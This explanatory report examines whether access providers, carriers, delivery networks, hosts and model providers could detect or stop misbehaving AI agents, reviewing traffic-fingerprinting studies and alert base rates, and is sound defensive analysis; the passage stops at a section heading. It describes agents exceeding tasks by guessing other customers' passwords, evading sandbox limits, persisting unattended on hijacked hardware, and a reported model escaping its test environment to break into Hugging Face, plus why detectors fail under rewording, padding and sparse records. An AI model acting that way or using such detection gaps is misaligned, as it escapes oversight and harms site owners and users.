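# Could network operators detect or throttle misbehaving AI agents?

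## Network operators, AI agents and the traffic between them

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools, such as a web browser or a command line. Most agents use the internet both to reach the model, which usually runs on somebody else's computers, and to reach whatever they act on, such as a shop, a mailbox or a company's server. That data crosses equipment belonging to network operators, meaning the companies that carry or route internet traffic, provide domain name services, or host the machines sending the traffic. Could these companies detect an agent that a person is misusing or that has gone beyond its instructions, and could they slow it down or cut it off?

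HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), which draws on traffic to websites the firm protects, describes agents completing purchases on their own as largely theoretical before 2025. Agent traffic then grew quickly. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta's personal agent, Muse, made 29.1 million requests across the network of the bot-detection company DataDome in its first 12 days of full availability, which began on 22 September 2026. Misbehaving agents were already an urgent concern by then, because OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that one of its models got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with no human directing it, according to TechTarget's *Protecting your business from rogue bots*.

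### One task, step by step

Suppose someone at home asks an agent on their laptop to fetch last month's invoice from a supplier's website. The program on the laptop can't decide much by itself, so it sends the request, along with a list of its tools, to a model provider, a company that runs an AI model and sells access to it over the internet.

To reach a model provider, the laptop needs the provider's IP address, the number network equipment uses to deliver data. It gets the address from a domain-name resolver, a service that turns names into IP addresses. Then it splits the message into packets, small chunks that each carry the addresses of sender and destination. The packets go first to the access provider, the internet company that connects the home. From there they often cross a backbone carrier, which moves traffic over long distances between networks. They end up at the model provider's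 servers, which may be in the data centre of a hosting provider. Hosting providers rent out servers, or share one physical computer among several customers by dividing it into virtual machines or containers.

The model's reply, an instruction to open the supplier's login page, returns along much the same path. The laptop then does a second lookup and opens a second connection, this time to the website. Many sites sit behind a content delivery network, a company whose servers answer visitors on the site's behalf, keep copies of its pages and filter out attacks. If the delivery network has no copy of the page, it fetches one from the site's own server, which usually belongs to a hosting provider. Once the page reaches the laptop, the program sends its text, or a picture of it, to the model, which returns the next step. This repeats, dozens of times in a longer job, until the model's output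 indicates that it has the invoice.

An AI agent produces two streams of traffic. Inference traffic passes between the agent's program and the model that directs it, and tool traffic passes between the agent and the websites, services or machines it acts on. In the invoice example, the model provider never connects to the supplier, but the program copies each result back to the model. The provider therefore receives a nearly complete account of the job, while the supplier receives some page requests from a home address.

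The companies in between see much less, because most of this traffic is encrypted in transit, meaning that the two ends of a connection scramble the data so that only they can read it. The companies can still see the addresses and the size, number and timing of the packets. An operator can use these to compile a flow record, which summarises one connection by its endpoints, ports (numbers that separate the services on one machine), duration and volume, without any content. Patterns in this data, called traffic fingerprints, can sometimes reveal more. Among the carriers, only the content delivery network can read the laptop's requests. It has to read them to answer them, so the laptop's encrypted connection ends there.

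An owner's access provider carries less of an agent's traffic when the agent runs in the cloud instead of on a laptop. Muse works in its own cloud virtual machine, with its own browser, and in the sample that Pogorelec reports, 99.3% of its requests came from cloud and delivery-network infrastructure. The access provider carries only the conversation between a phone and Meta, while the tool traffic starts in a data centre and may never cross a home line. More agents could run this way. *How AI agents are reshaping the internet* (Nandlall, 2026) suggests that agents could shift work from customers' devices to distributed computing networks, which would change where data travels.

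### What each party can see and switch off

The model provider is not strictly a network operator, but a map without it would leave out the party with the best view.

| Party | What it can normally see | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Access provider | Which customer's line sent the data, the addresses at the far end, volume and timing, often the names of the sites; no encrypted content | One customer's line, or its customers' traffic to chosen addresses |
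| Backbone carrier | Addresses, volumes and timing across very many connections, often from samples; rarely which household or program is behind them | The link to a customer network, or the route to a range of addresses |
| Domain-name resolver | The names that a machine looks up, and when; nothing that follows | Its own answer to a lookup, which affects only the people using that resolver |
| Content delivery network | Readable requests to the sites it serves; nothing sent to other sites | Requests to those sites, by sender or by type, usually as the site's owner chooses |
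| Hosting provider | Who pays for a machine, how hard it works, where its traffic goes; normally not what is in its memory | The machine, its network access or the customer's whole account |
| Model provider | The task, each instruction and each result sent back, plus the account behind them | The account, and with it the agent's supply of decisions |

The table describes what is technically possible in the normal case, but companies often see less than they could. For example, Doug Dawson, a consultant to small American internet providers, writes in POTs and PANs' *Beware the Bots* (2026) that most of them will not know where automated traffic comes from. He also reports that Lumen, a large backbone carrier, has begun to bill bot networks for actual usage rather than for capacity, as carriers traditionally have. To do that, Lumen needs to know which customer is sending the traffic, but not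 what any particular program is doing, which is what matters for identifying a misbehaving agent.

Resolvers may deliberately discard the data that identifies who made a query. Cloudflare, which runs both a content delivery network and the public resolver 1.1.1.1, commits to keeping only the queries, without anything that identifies who made them, and to deleting source addresses within 25 hours. Such a log could show that many machines looked up a suspicious name, but nobody could use it a week later to trace a lookup to a particular agent.

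Delivery networks can observe and control agent traffic, within limits. Cloudflare (2025) reported peaks of more than 129 million web requests per second, and Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, say that more than 20% of the web is behind the company's network. Its customers can already block agents through a routine product setting. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced defaults, effective 15 September 2026, under which new sites block the "Agent" category and crawlers that gather training data on pages that carry advertisements. Site owners can also set separate rules for each of the most popular personal agents. However, these controls only govern who may read a page, and they require the agent to be recognised first. Pogorelec points out that controls that rely on a bot's name do not affect agents that browse through a regular browser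 without using one.

### Who is behind the agent, and where its model runs

"Misbehaving agent" covers three different situations. In one, the agent does exactly what its user wants, but the user is misusing it. HUMAN Security studied traffic from publicly exposed installations of OpenClaw, an agent program that works across applications on its user's behalf. It found routine automation, but also some installations faking visits from social media and others rapidly guessing at hidden directories on web servers, a common step before a break-in.

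In another case, the agent exceeds its task. For example, the invoice agent can't log in, so it starts trying other customers' passwords. Its owner never asked for that and would stop it if they knew.

Some agents run with nobody in control. In the mild case, someone starts an agent on a rented server and forgets about it while the hosting company keeps charging their card. In the severe case, an agent keeps itself running on machines whose owners don't know it is there.

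Network operators usually can't tell from traffic whether an agent is exceeding its task, being misused by a person, or running with nobody in control. A burst of password guesses produces the same packets whether a criminal ordered it or a model improvised it. But the operator's options depend on which case it is. If an agent is exceeding its task, its owner will want it stopped too, and a phone call may be enough. If a person is misusing the agent, they have every reason to come back through another company after the first one cuts them off. If nobody is in control, there is no one to call, and the operator can do little except cut the connection or the power.

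Where the model runs matters at least as much, because it decides whether there is any inference traffic to find.

When an agent uses a model provider's service, every decision passes through that company, which can read it and close the account. The program on the laptop may keep running after that, but it gets no further instructions from that model. Internet access providers can see connections to the model provider's addresses, but blocking those addresses would cut off every other customer who uses the same service. HUMAN Security describes password-stealing malware that criminals adapted to OpenClaw and that takes API keys, the codes a program uses to identify itself to an online service. An agent using a stolen key runs on the victim's account, so closing the account also cuts off the victim.

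Some developers publish their models' trained parameters, and anyone can run such an open-weight model on rented hardware without involving a model provider. The inference traffic may then stay within one building, or even a single machine, where access providers and backbone carriers see none of it. The hosting provider can shut the agent down, but it lacks the record of inputs and outputs that a model provider would have. It knows who pays for the hardware and where the traffic goes, and it has to infer the rest from that.

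When an agent runs on hijacked or private hardware, its inference traffic may never cross a public network. Operators are then left with its tool traffic and perhaps a command channel, the connection through which hijacked machines or cooperating agents receive instructions. Defenders have long targeted the command channels of botnets, groups of hijacked devices under remote control, but an agent whose model runs on the same machine may not need such a channel. The access provider can still disconnect the line, but if the machine was hijacked, this cuts off a customer who did nothing wrong. The largest open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer or a camera has, so an agent spread over hijacked household devices would have to use a small model or connect to a larger one elsewhere, and that connection would create traffic an operator might see.

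The prospects for detecting and stopping a misbehaving agent are fairly good when it exceeds its task while using a commercial model, because its owner wants it stopped and the provider can read what it is doing. They are poor if the agent runs on hijacked hardware with nobody in control, since there is no account to close and there may be no inference traffic to detect.

### How much of the traffic is automated

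An operator looking for AI agents has to distinguish them from a great deal of other automated traffic. Bots, meaning automated programs of every kind, made 35.49% of web requests on Cloudflare's network in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.13% a year earlier. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) took this figure, the soundest recent one, from Cloudflare's public data on 1 October. The figure is provisional. It includes a jump of about two percentage points that appeared in the United States, Germany and Singapore on the same day, 24 September, and TechnologyChecker suspects a change in how Cloudflare classifies requests.

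A higher figure is better known. *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 3 June Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, posted data showing bots at 57.4%. Headlines announced that machines now outnumber people online. Both figures come from the same network, but the higher one counts only requests for HTML pages, the text files at the core of websites, according to the label in Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview*. A person's browser also requests images, scripts and fonts, while many crawlers request only the text, which probably explains much of the gap.

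Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) attributes more than 53% of web traffic in 2025 to bots. TechnologyChecker notes that Imperva, a security firm, measures the traffic it defends, where bots concentrate. The analyst Rudy Yang told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, that no company can see the whole web. Cloudflare's two figures count requests rather than the volume of data, which is what fills an access provider's lines. Dawson states in POTs and PANs that bots make up nearly two-thirds of "the traffic on our networks", but he gives no measurement to support this. He adds that bots have not yet made a big impact on the lines that run to customers' premises.

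Agents make up a small part of AI traffic, whichever estimate of the total is used. HUMAN Security found that in December 2025, crawlers collecting training data made up 74% of AI-driven traffic, scrapers fetching fresh information for AI products 24%, and agents 1.7%. Agent traffic had grown 7,851% in a year, from almost nothing. More recent data look similar. DataDome counted nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests in the third quarter of 2026, but Pogorelec's breakdown shows that this label includes crawlers, and that two Meta crawlers alone produced half the total. Agentic browsers, the category that includes Muse, made 58.2 million requests in September, under 1% of the roughly 8 billion requests in an average month that quarter.

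Some published breakdowns of traffic don't add up. Rijo attributes 50.6% of all traffic to training crawlers and 10.7% to search bots, a total of 61.3%, but puts bots of every kind at 57.4%. The 50.6% is almost certainly a share of crawler requests, since Weiss and colleagues report that training made up 52% of crawler requests in June.

The agent figures are probably too low, though nobody can say by how much. Cloudflare Radar's *Glossary* says its AI category relies on a public list of user agents, the labels that programs attach to their own requests. An agent that drives an ordinary browser may carry no such label. False labels can also inflate the count. HUMAN Security found that a significant portion of requests claiming to be bots from ChatGPT, Mistral or Perplexity did not come from those companies' infrastructure. These firms also measure traffic arriving at websites, so their counts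 leave out inference traffic and anything an agent does to a machine they don't protect.

Prince expects automated traffic to reach a thousand times the level of human traffic by about 2031, though he told his interviewer that all his earlier predictions on the subject had been wrong. Dawson thinks the forecast is exaggerated but writes in POTs and PANs that even a tenth of that growth would mean momentous changes for internet providers.

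Location is a more useful clue than volume. In June, bots made 76.6% of web requests from Singapore and 49.4% of those from the United States, compared with 11.8% from Mexico. TechnologyChecker observes that the countries with the highest bot shares are data-centre hubs. PPC Land names Hesse and North Holland as the leading regions for bot traffic in Germany and the Netherlands, and both have far more data centres than expected for their populations. Much automated traffic therefore seems to start on machines in data centres, where a hosting provider can often identify the customer. An access provider may have no part in the connection.

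## What encrypted traffic reveals about an AI agent

Access providers and backbone carriers can see where an agent's packets go, but they can rarely read the contents. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's public data, provisionally puts the encrypted share of web requests in September at 99.1% for traffic that looks human and 88.7% for traffic that looks automated. About one automated request in nine is therefore still readable as it crosses the network, but agents probably send few of these, because model providers generally accept only encrypted connections and an agent that uses an ordinary browser gets the browser's encryption. To learn anything about an agent, a carrier therefore has to work with metadata, meaning whatever stays visible when the content is encrypted.

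### What encryption hides and what it leaves

Most web traffic uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption protocol behind addresses that begin with "https". Two machines start a TLS connection with a handshake, a short exchange in which they agree on secret keys. They then use the keys to scramble everything that follows.

A carrier can see the addresses, size, direction and timing of the packets, and can usually read the name of the website too. The name appears in plain text in the Client Hello, the opening message of the handshake, because one server often hosts many sites and needs the name to select the right one. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) describes this name as perhaps the most sensitive information that TLS 1.3, the current version, leaves unencrypted.

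When the agent fetches an invoice, the access provider would see a connection from the customer's line to the model provider, another to the supplier's website, and data passing over both in turn for a minute or two. It would not see that an agent was at work. Canale and Soulis (2026) point out in *Detecting Shadow AI*, a study of unapproved agents on company computers, that the network can't show which program opened a connection. A person who asks a chatbot a question in one browser tab and looks for an invoice in another connects to the same two domain names.

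### Why the server name is disappearing

A website's name also appears in the domain lookup that comes before the connection, and lookups have traditionally been sent in plain text. Encryption protects a lookup on its way to the resolver, but the resolver must still read it to answer. So encryption hides a customer's lookups from their access provider only if the customer uses a resolver run by someone else, which browsers and operating systems make easy.

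Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) protects the site's name in the handshake. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published it as a proposed standard in March 2026. The company that hosts a website publishes an encryption key, normally through the domain name system. The visitor's browser uses this key to encrypt an opening message that contains the site's real name. It then places the encrypted message inside a second one, which shows only harmless values such as the host's own public name. A carrier can see which host someone is connecting to, but not which of its sites. Software that has no key for a site can send a dummy ECH field instead, so the presence of the field doesn't show that a name is hidden.

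ECH does not hide IP addresses. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) considers ECH from the standpoint of a state that collects traffic in bulk, and concludes that hiding a server's name achieves little if the server has its own IP address. Where many sites share addresses on a content delivery network, the observer has to rely on packet sizes and timing, which are noisy and take a lot of computing to analyze.

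Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues scanned more than 13 million domains and found 1.1 million active ECH deployments. Cloudflare controlled 99.99% of them. Roughly one in five Firefox clients start an ECH handshake on a given day. For now, then, carriers are losing the ability to see the names of sites behind Cloudflare, though Cloudflare can still see them.

Two other technologies, QUIC and virtual private networks (VPNs), hide different information from operators. QUIC, a newer transport protocol that many browsers and large websites support, has TLS built in. It also encrypts the packet numbers and acknowledgements that the older protocol, TCP, leaves readable. Operators have long used these to find where packets are being lost or delayed. QUIC doesn't hide the server name from a determined observer unless the browser also uses ECH. A VPN hides much more, because it carries all of a machine's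 traffic inside one encrypted connection to the VPN company's server. The access provider then sees one destination and the combined volume and timing of the customer's traffic, while the VPN company can see what the access provider used to see.

In the IETF's ECH standard, Rescorla and colleagues briefly acknowledge that some uses of the hidden information may break, such as load balancing, which spreads visitors across servers. For networks that companies manage, they suggest switching ECH off on the company's computers, or intercepting and decrypting the connections. Neither remedy is of much use to an access provider, which doesn't manage its customers' laptops. The standard also classes a filter that reads unencrypted packet contents as a passive attacker. This makes sense from a protocol designer's point of view, because the protocol can't distinguish a provider that blocks malware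 from an eavesdropper.

*Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* (Campling, Vixie and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on what operators lose, particularly in threat detection and filtering. It is an independent draft, not an agreed IETF position, and two of its five authors work for Broadcom, which sells network security products.

If a model provider has its own IP addresses, a carrier can compile a list of them and see which customers use the service, even without seeing a domain name. If the provider sits behind a shared delivery network, the name may be the only clue. Canale and Soulis's detector runs on the employee's own computer, but it could still attribute a connection to a provider behind a shared network only during the one to five minutes that the computer's record of recent lookups held the provider's name. Some agents also reach their model through a reseller or a relay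 with an uninformative name.

### The rhythm of model calls and tool use

Packet sizes and timing are harder to hide than domain names, and an agent's loop of model calls and tool use gives them a distinctive pattern. The agent uploads data to the model, waits while the model computes, receives the reply as a stream of small packets, and then perhaps looks up a domain and downloads something before the next upload.

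In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) present a recording of the network traffic from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as it answers a question. Bursts of traffic appear near the start of each step, and the traffic differs between steps. A web search consists almost entirely of traffic to and from the model provider, because the provider's servers do the searching. Opening a particular page also produces a domain lookup and a download from the site. An access provider would therefore see some of the agent's tool use as separate connections, but would be unable to distinguish other tool use from the model thinking.

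*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found similar patterns in customised versions of ChatGPT. An agent that generates images sends a text description, and after a pause there is a large transfer. One that draws diagrams pauses for a long time while it waits for an outside service. Conversation without tools produces a fairly even flow of traffic.

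### How to make and test a traffic fingerprint

Researchers developed traffic fingerprinting to identify which website a person was visiting. Zhang and colleagues note that it can work even on people who use a VPN or Tor, a network that relays traffic to hide who is communicating with whom. The procedure for agents is much the same.

First, a program records the time, direction and size of every packet that passes. The researchers run the agent themselves many times, so they can label each recording with what the agent was doing.

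The next step is to split the recording into flows, each consisting of the packets between one pair of addresses and ports. A single task can produce many flows, with an average of about 89 per run in ANT (276,417 flows across 3,114 runs). Some methods classify each flow and combine the answers, while others treat all the packets of a run as one sequence. Both approaches require knowing which packets belong to the same task.

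Classifiers need inputs of a fixed form, so the researchers summarise each recording as a set of numbers, called features. Zhang and colleagues divide every recording into 1,800 equal slices of time and count the packets and bytes going each way in each slice, which gives 7,200 numbers. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, instead calculate 168 statistics, many of which describe bursts, which they define as unbroken runs of data packets in the same direction.

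They then train a classifier on most of the labelled recordings and test it on the rest. The classifier may be a neural network or a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees that vote on the answer.

How they score the test matters a great deal. Suppose that 20 out of 209 recordings show an attack. A detector that calls every recording harmless is right 90% of the time and useless. Two other measures expose it. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector catches, here zero, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The F1 score combines them:

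F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both precision and recall are high. With many classes, such as 50 different agents, researchers usually calculate F1 for each class and report the average, called macro F1. Balanced accuracy is the average recall across all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. A detector that labels every recording harmless has a recall of 100% for harmless recordings and 0% for attacks, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

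### From conversations to agents

This work follows earlier attacks on the privacy of chatbot users. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most services send each token as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides a token's text but not its length. In 2024 Roy Weiss, Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues used the resulting sequence of packet sizes to reconstruct parts of a model's replies. Providers responded by sending several tokens together and by padding messages with meaningless bytes so that messages of different lengths look the same size. Zhang and colleagues consider these defences largely effective against the reconstruction of conversations. According to Pouryousef and colleagues, *Whisper Leak*, which McDonald and Or published in 2025, uses packet sizes and timing to infer only whether a conversation concerns a chosen topic.

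Someone observing an agent's traffic may want to know what the software is and what job it is doing. Zhang and colleagues built AgentPrint to identify the agent. They took the 50 most popular customised ChatGPTs that used tools, generated 150 prompts for each and recorded the traffic while an automated browser held the conversations. This produced 7,311 usable recordings. AgentPrint identified the agents with a macro F1 of 0.866, which is impressive for a choice among 50, especially as the researchers gave agents with similar functions identical prompts to make them harder to tell apart.

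The score is based partly on traffic to other websites that the browser contacted during the conversation, for example because an agent offered a link. It falls to 0.824 with only the connection to ChatGPT. The researchers also sorted recordings into five types of behaviour, such as image generation and plain text. The main text reports an F1 of 0.924 for this task, but the appendix reports 0.889.

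Some of AgentPrint's design choices made the task easier. The researchers used the agents themselves to help write prompts that would trigger each agent's special functions, and discarded short conversations in which no tool was used. A customised ChatGPT is also a narrow kind of agent. Its tools run on OpenAI's servers, so most of the tool traffic never crosses the customer's line. AgentPrint therefore shows what an access provider might learn about a customer who uses an agent in the cloud. ANT is a better guide to programs that act from the customer's own laptop.

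### Naming the model and the task

Pouryousef and colleagues tested whether traffic reveals which model is answering. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten models, repeating each prompt 100 times. The paper's summary and introduction report a balanced accuracy of 97.7% at identifying the model, while the main results table gives 95.7%. Guessing would give 10%.

Bursts carried most of the information, and burst statistics alone were enough for 94.2%. Two models built on the same base, one with further training in scientific reasoning, were still easy to distinguish. The researchers conclude that the fingerprint reflects the whole serving system, including how it splits and sends text, and not just the model's design.

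In principle, this could help a carrier find inference traffic going to a server that isn't on any list of model providers, such as a rented machine running an open-weight model. However, every recording in the test came from a language model, so the results don't show whether the classifier could distinguish a model's replies from video calls and file downloads. Although the title refers to cloud services, the researchers ran all ten models on their own server. The models were small, with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters.

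The same paper covers teams of two to five agents working together on ten types of job, including bug fixing, contract analysis and bargaining. The observer saw the traffic between the agents and their model, but not the messages between agents. It identified the type of job with a balanced accuracy of about 86%, although the paper's summary cites a best result of 90.7%. When the researchers removed all features based on packet sizes and volumes, the observer still achieved 54% to 59% using the pattern of timing and turns.

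They also tested what happens when the observer sees only some of the agents' traffic, as a network operator normally would. When the observer saw only one agent's traffic, accuracy was 66.5% if the agents talked to each other directly and 78.0% if a central planner directed them. With up to four agents visible, accuracy rose to 84.3% and 85.9% respectively. So a carrier that serves only one member of a team might still be able to tell what sort of job the team is doing, if it had trained on that sort of job.

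### Does any of this detect harmful intent?

AgentPrint identifies agents, and the benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues identifies models and types of work. Neither tests whether an agent is misbehaving. The benchmark does include adversarial requests, but only ten, and they go to a model that has no tools to act with.

ANT does test for misuse. Li and colleagues recorded three agent programs (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code) in five combinations with different models. In 416 of the 3,114 runs, the agent misbehaved by writing code for known attack techniques, trying to get around the limits of a restricted programming environment, or attacking a deliberately vulnerable practice website. The rest were ordinary work such as fixing bugs, answering questions and checking scientific claims. The researchers then gave 13 existing traffic classifiers only packet headers, sizes,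 directions and timing, with the IP addresses masked.

The test set contained 189 harmless runs and 20 malicious ones, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been 90.4% accurate. All 13 classifiers were more than 90% accurate, but seven of them caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. One of those seven caught three of the 20 and was also 90.4% accurate.

Detection depended heavily on the type of misuse. Four classifiers caught nearly every attack on the practice website but none of the other two kinds of misuse. Their overall recall was 25% to 30%, which implies that only about six of the 20 malicious runs were website attacks. Probing a site for weaknesses involves requests that are rare in ordinary work, and this shows in the traffic. When an agent writes malicious code, it exchanges text with a model as it would for any other code, and the difference is in the encrypted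 text.

Deep Fingerprinting, which the researchers borrowed from website fingerprinting, was among the methods that did better across the board. It caught 17 of the 20 malicious runs and wrongly flagged two of the 189 harmless ones. This is the best reason to think that traffic can reveal more than the crude cases. But with only 20 malicious runs, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is wide, from about 62% to 97%. The training and test runs also came from the same 20 tasks, three of them malicious, so the classifier may have learned to recognise those particular tasks rather than anything that malicious tasks have in common.

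ANT's malicious runs also don't include an agent that exceeded its instructions or kept running with nobody in control. In each one, a person had set the agent a harmful task. If the invoice agent started trying other customers' passwords, a classifier might detect the repeated login attempts, as it detected the attacks on the practice website. If the agent instead logged in normally and downloaded a file unrelated to its task, the traffic would probably look like its assigned work.

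Li and colleagues also tried to identify the kind of work and the individual steps. The best classifier identified which of five kinds of work the agent was doing in 72.7% of cases. For single steps, of which there were 47 types, accuracy ranged from 35.5% to 46.2%. Model calls were more useful than tool traffic for recognising the kind of work. When the researchers retrained eight classifiers on model calls alone, average accuracy on this task rose by 5.6 percentage points, and without the model calls it fell by 4.3 points. This puts operators that see only the tool traffic, such as a hosting provider that serves the target, at a disadvantage.

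### How far the results carry to a real network

In all three experiments, the researchers could list in advance everything the classifier might encounter, which a carrier can't do. AgentPrint is a partial exception, because Zhang and colleagues also tested it with 166 agents it had not been trained to identify, and its F1 score dropped only slightly, to 0.848. But the unfamiliar agents supplied only 428 recordings, compared with 7,311 from the familiar ones. On a real network, unfamiliar traffic would outnumber familiar traffic, and by a much larger ratio.

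Worse, none of the three papers includes traffic unrelated to AI. A carrier would first have to find the agents among backups, software updates and streamed films, and some ordinary programs behave very much like agents. Canale and Soulis wrote harmless programs that did the same things as their test agents but connected to a service without AI. Two simple rules based on behaviour flagged all of these programs. With so much other traffic on a network, even a low false-positive rate would produce more alarms than anyone could investigate.

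The recordings were also unusually clean. Li and colleagues gave each run its own isolated virtual network. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded traffic on the machines involved and assumed that the observer could tell exactly where each interaction begins and ends. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the user talks to one agent at a time and does nothing else significant online. In a household, several people and devices usually share one public address, so an access provider would have to work out which of the hundreds of flows on the line belonged to one agent's task before classifying them. This would be even harder in an office or behind a VPN.

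The experiments used every packet, but large carriers generally keep flow records instead, often compiled from a small sample of packets, because storing details of every packet would be too expensive. Flow records omit the order and timing of individual packets, on which most of these classifiers depend. None of the papers tests flow records directly, but two results come close. FlowLens, one of the classifiers in ANT, used four figures per flow: the number of packets, the number of bytes, the duration and the typical gap between packets. It caught four of the 20 malicious runs. In the benchmark, accuracy at naming the model fell sharply when only total volumes and directions were available.

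That collapse is the last row of the following table, which shows how the accuracy measured by Pouryousef and colleagues changed with the conditions.

| Change | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 candidate models instead of 5 | Model | 98.5% | 92.2% |
| Prompts reworded | Model | 93.2% | 69.5% |
| Model's randomness setting changed to 0.3 | Model | 93.2% | 75.0% |
| Agents organised differently from those in training | Type of job | 83.0% | 52.0% |
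| Only total volumes and directions available | Model | 95.7% | 30.2% |

The three middle rows matter because agent software changes all the time. An update can reword the instructions that a program sends to its model, replace the model or change how several agents share the work. The classifiers stayed well above chance after such changes, but they lost between 18 and 31 percentage points. An operator would have to keep collecting fresh examples from every agent it wanted to recognise. That need not be expensive, since Li and colleagues spent $2,176.50 on their whole collection, about 70 cents a run. But the operator would always lag behind agents that nobody had recorded yet, including any that a criminal had written for private use.

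Padding by model providers adds to the difficulty, but it probably affects some results more than others. A typical scheme combines the tokens from a short period into one message and rounds its size up to a multiple of, say, 32 bytes. AgentPrint totals packets and bytes over slices of time, so a few extra bytes should make little difference, and Zhang and colleagues tested it on OpenAI's live service. The benchmark seems more vulnerable because its server sent each piece of text as a separate message and much of the accuracy came from exact sizes. The smallest burst in a reply, for instance, hardly ever varied for a given model and took eight different values across the ten models. Rounding could erase several of those differences, so 97.7% is likely too high for a commercial service that pads its messages.

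Pouryousef and colleagues argue that a thorough defence would have to reshape the whole traffic pattern, which would use some extra bandwidth and add some delay. Model providers have a good reason to consider it, since the same patterns reveal information about their customers. Zhang and colleagues asked 49 people which agents they would use at work and simulated an observer who identified those agents as reliably as AgentPrint does. The observer's top three guesses included the person's occupational category 69.1% of the time. An access provider that learned to recognise agents would gain this kind of information about all its customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong, and wiretap law may forbid such monitoring. If model providers respond by disguising their traffic more thoroughly, carriers will have even less evidence when an agent misbehaves.

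## Telling a misbehaving agent from ordinary automation

When a traffic classifier flags a customer's line, the access provider still has to find out whether an AI agent produced the traffic, who is responsible for it, and whether it is doing harm. Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. A faulty backup program can overload a server with no AI involved, while the invoice agent from the earlier example may clearly be an AI agent and belong to a known customer, yet be doing its job properly.

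AI involvement is often the hardest of these to prove. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) warns that in many incidents AI assistance is invisible in telemetry, the records that machines and networks produce automatically. Sophos, a security company, could prove it in one case because, unusually, the attackers' development framework was still on a device it could examine. An operator can often act without knowing whether an AI was involved. If password guesses are going out from one line to 500 servers, the access provider has reason to step in whether or not a model chose the passwords. AI involvement matters more afterwards, when someone has to decide whether to alert a model provider.

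### Behaviour that suggests harm

Network operators have looked for signs of abuse since long before AI agents existed. The same signs apply to agents, but all of them also have innocent explanations.

| Signal | What an access provider or carrier sees | Common harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Port scan (trying many addresses or ports to find services that answer) | Many very short connections, most of them unanswered | Researchers surveying the internet; a company checking its own servers |
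| Burst of failed logins | Repeated short connections to one service; only the service knows that the logins failed | A program with an expired password |
| Unusual destinations | Traffic to places that the line has never contacted | A visitor, a new device, an agent doing research |
| Machine-speed sequences | Connections too fast or too regular for a person | Almost any automation |
| Contact with a decoy | Traffic to an address that has no legitimate users | Internet surveys; a mistyped address |

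AI agents make some of these signals less useful. An agent that compares prices may visit dozens of sites its owner has never opened, so unusual destinations are weaker evidence of misbehavior. Speed helps distinguish programs from people, but harmless programs are fast too.

In a May report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect further difficulties in detecting agents that carry out cyberattacks. Conventional attack software repeats itself, so defenders can learn its patterns. An agent can vary its methods from one target to the next, and inside a company's network it may use the same administrative tools as the company's approved agents.

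Canale and Soulis wrote harmless programs, which they call "behavioural twins", to imitate AI agents, and found that the two couldn't be told apart by behaviour alone. Behaviour may not reveal harm either, because a company's scan of its own servers and an attacker's scan of the same servers can consist of identical packets. Nothing in the packets shows that the company has permission and the attacker doesn't.

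### Why most alerts would be false

Misbehaving agents are probably rare among an access provider's customers, and rarity alone can make a good detector almost useless. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider serves 10 million lines, 100 of which host a misbehaving agent, and that its detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The detector would flag about 100,000 lines, of which only 95 host a misbehaving agent.

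True alerts: 100 × 0.95 = 95

False alerts: 9,999,900 × 0.01 = 99,999

Only about one alert in 1,050 is correct. For half of them to be correct, there would have to be just 95 false alerts, the same as the number of correct ones. That requires a false-positive rate of 95 ÷ 9,999,900, or about 1 in 105,000.

| False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
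| 1% | 95 | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 105,000 | 95 | 95 | 50% |

Improving the catch rate hardly helps. A detector that caught all 100 agents would add five true alerts to a pile of 100,000.

The 1% false-positive rate in this example is about what the best-performing classifier in the ANT experiment achieved, wrongly flagging two of 189 harmless runs. A test of that size is too small to show that a detector is good enough. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 1 in 105,000, a tester would need to run about 315,000 harmless cases without a false alarm.

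The weakest assumption is the number of misbehaving agents, which nobody knows. If there were 10,000 instead of 100, the same detector would produce 9,500 true alerts, but more than 90% of its alerts would still be false.

A company's security team would struggle with this many alerts. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which security operations centres received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and left 67% unreviewed. At that rate, 100,000 alerts would take about three weeks to arrive, but a detector that checks every line daily could produce that many every day. The report recommends using AI to sort alerts, and cites experiments in which AI agents roughly halved the number that people had to review, but halving 100,000 would still leave too many. The provider could skip the review and throttle every flagged line automatically, but it would then slow about 100,000 innocent households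 to reach 95 agents.

### What a second signal adds

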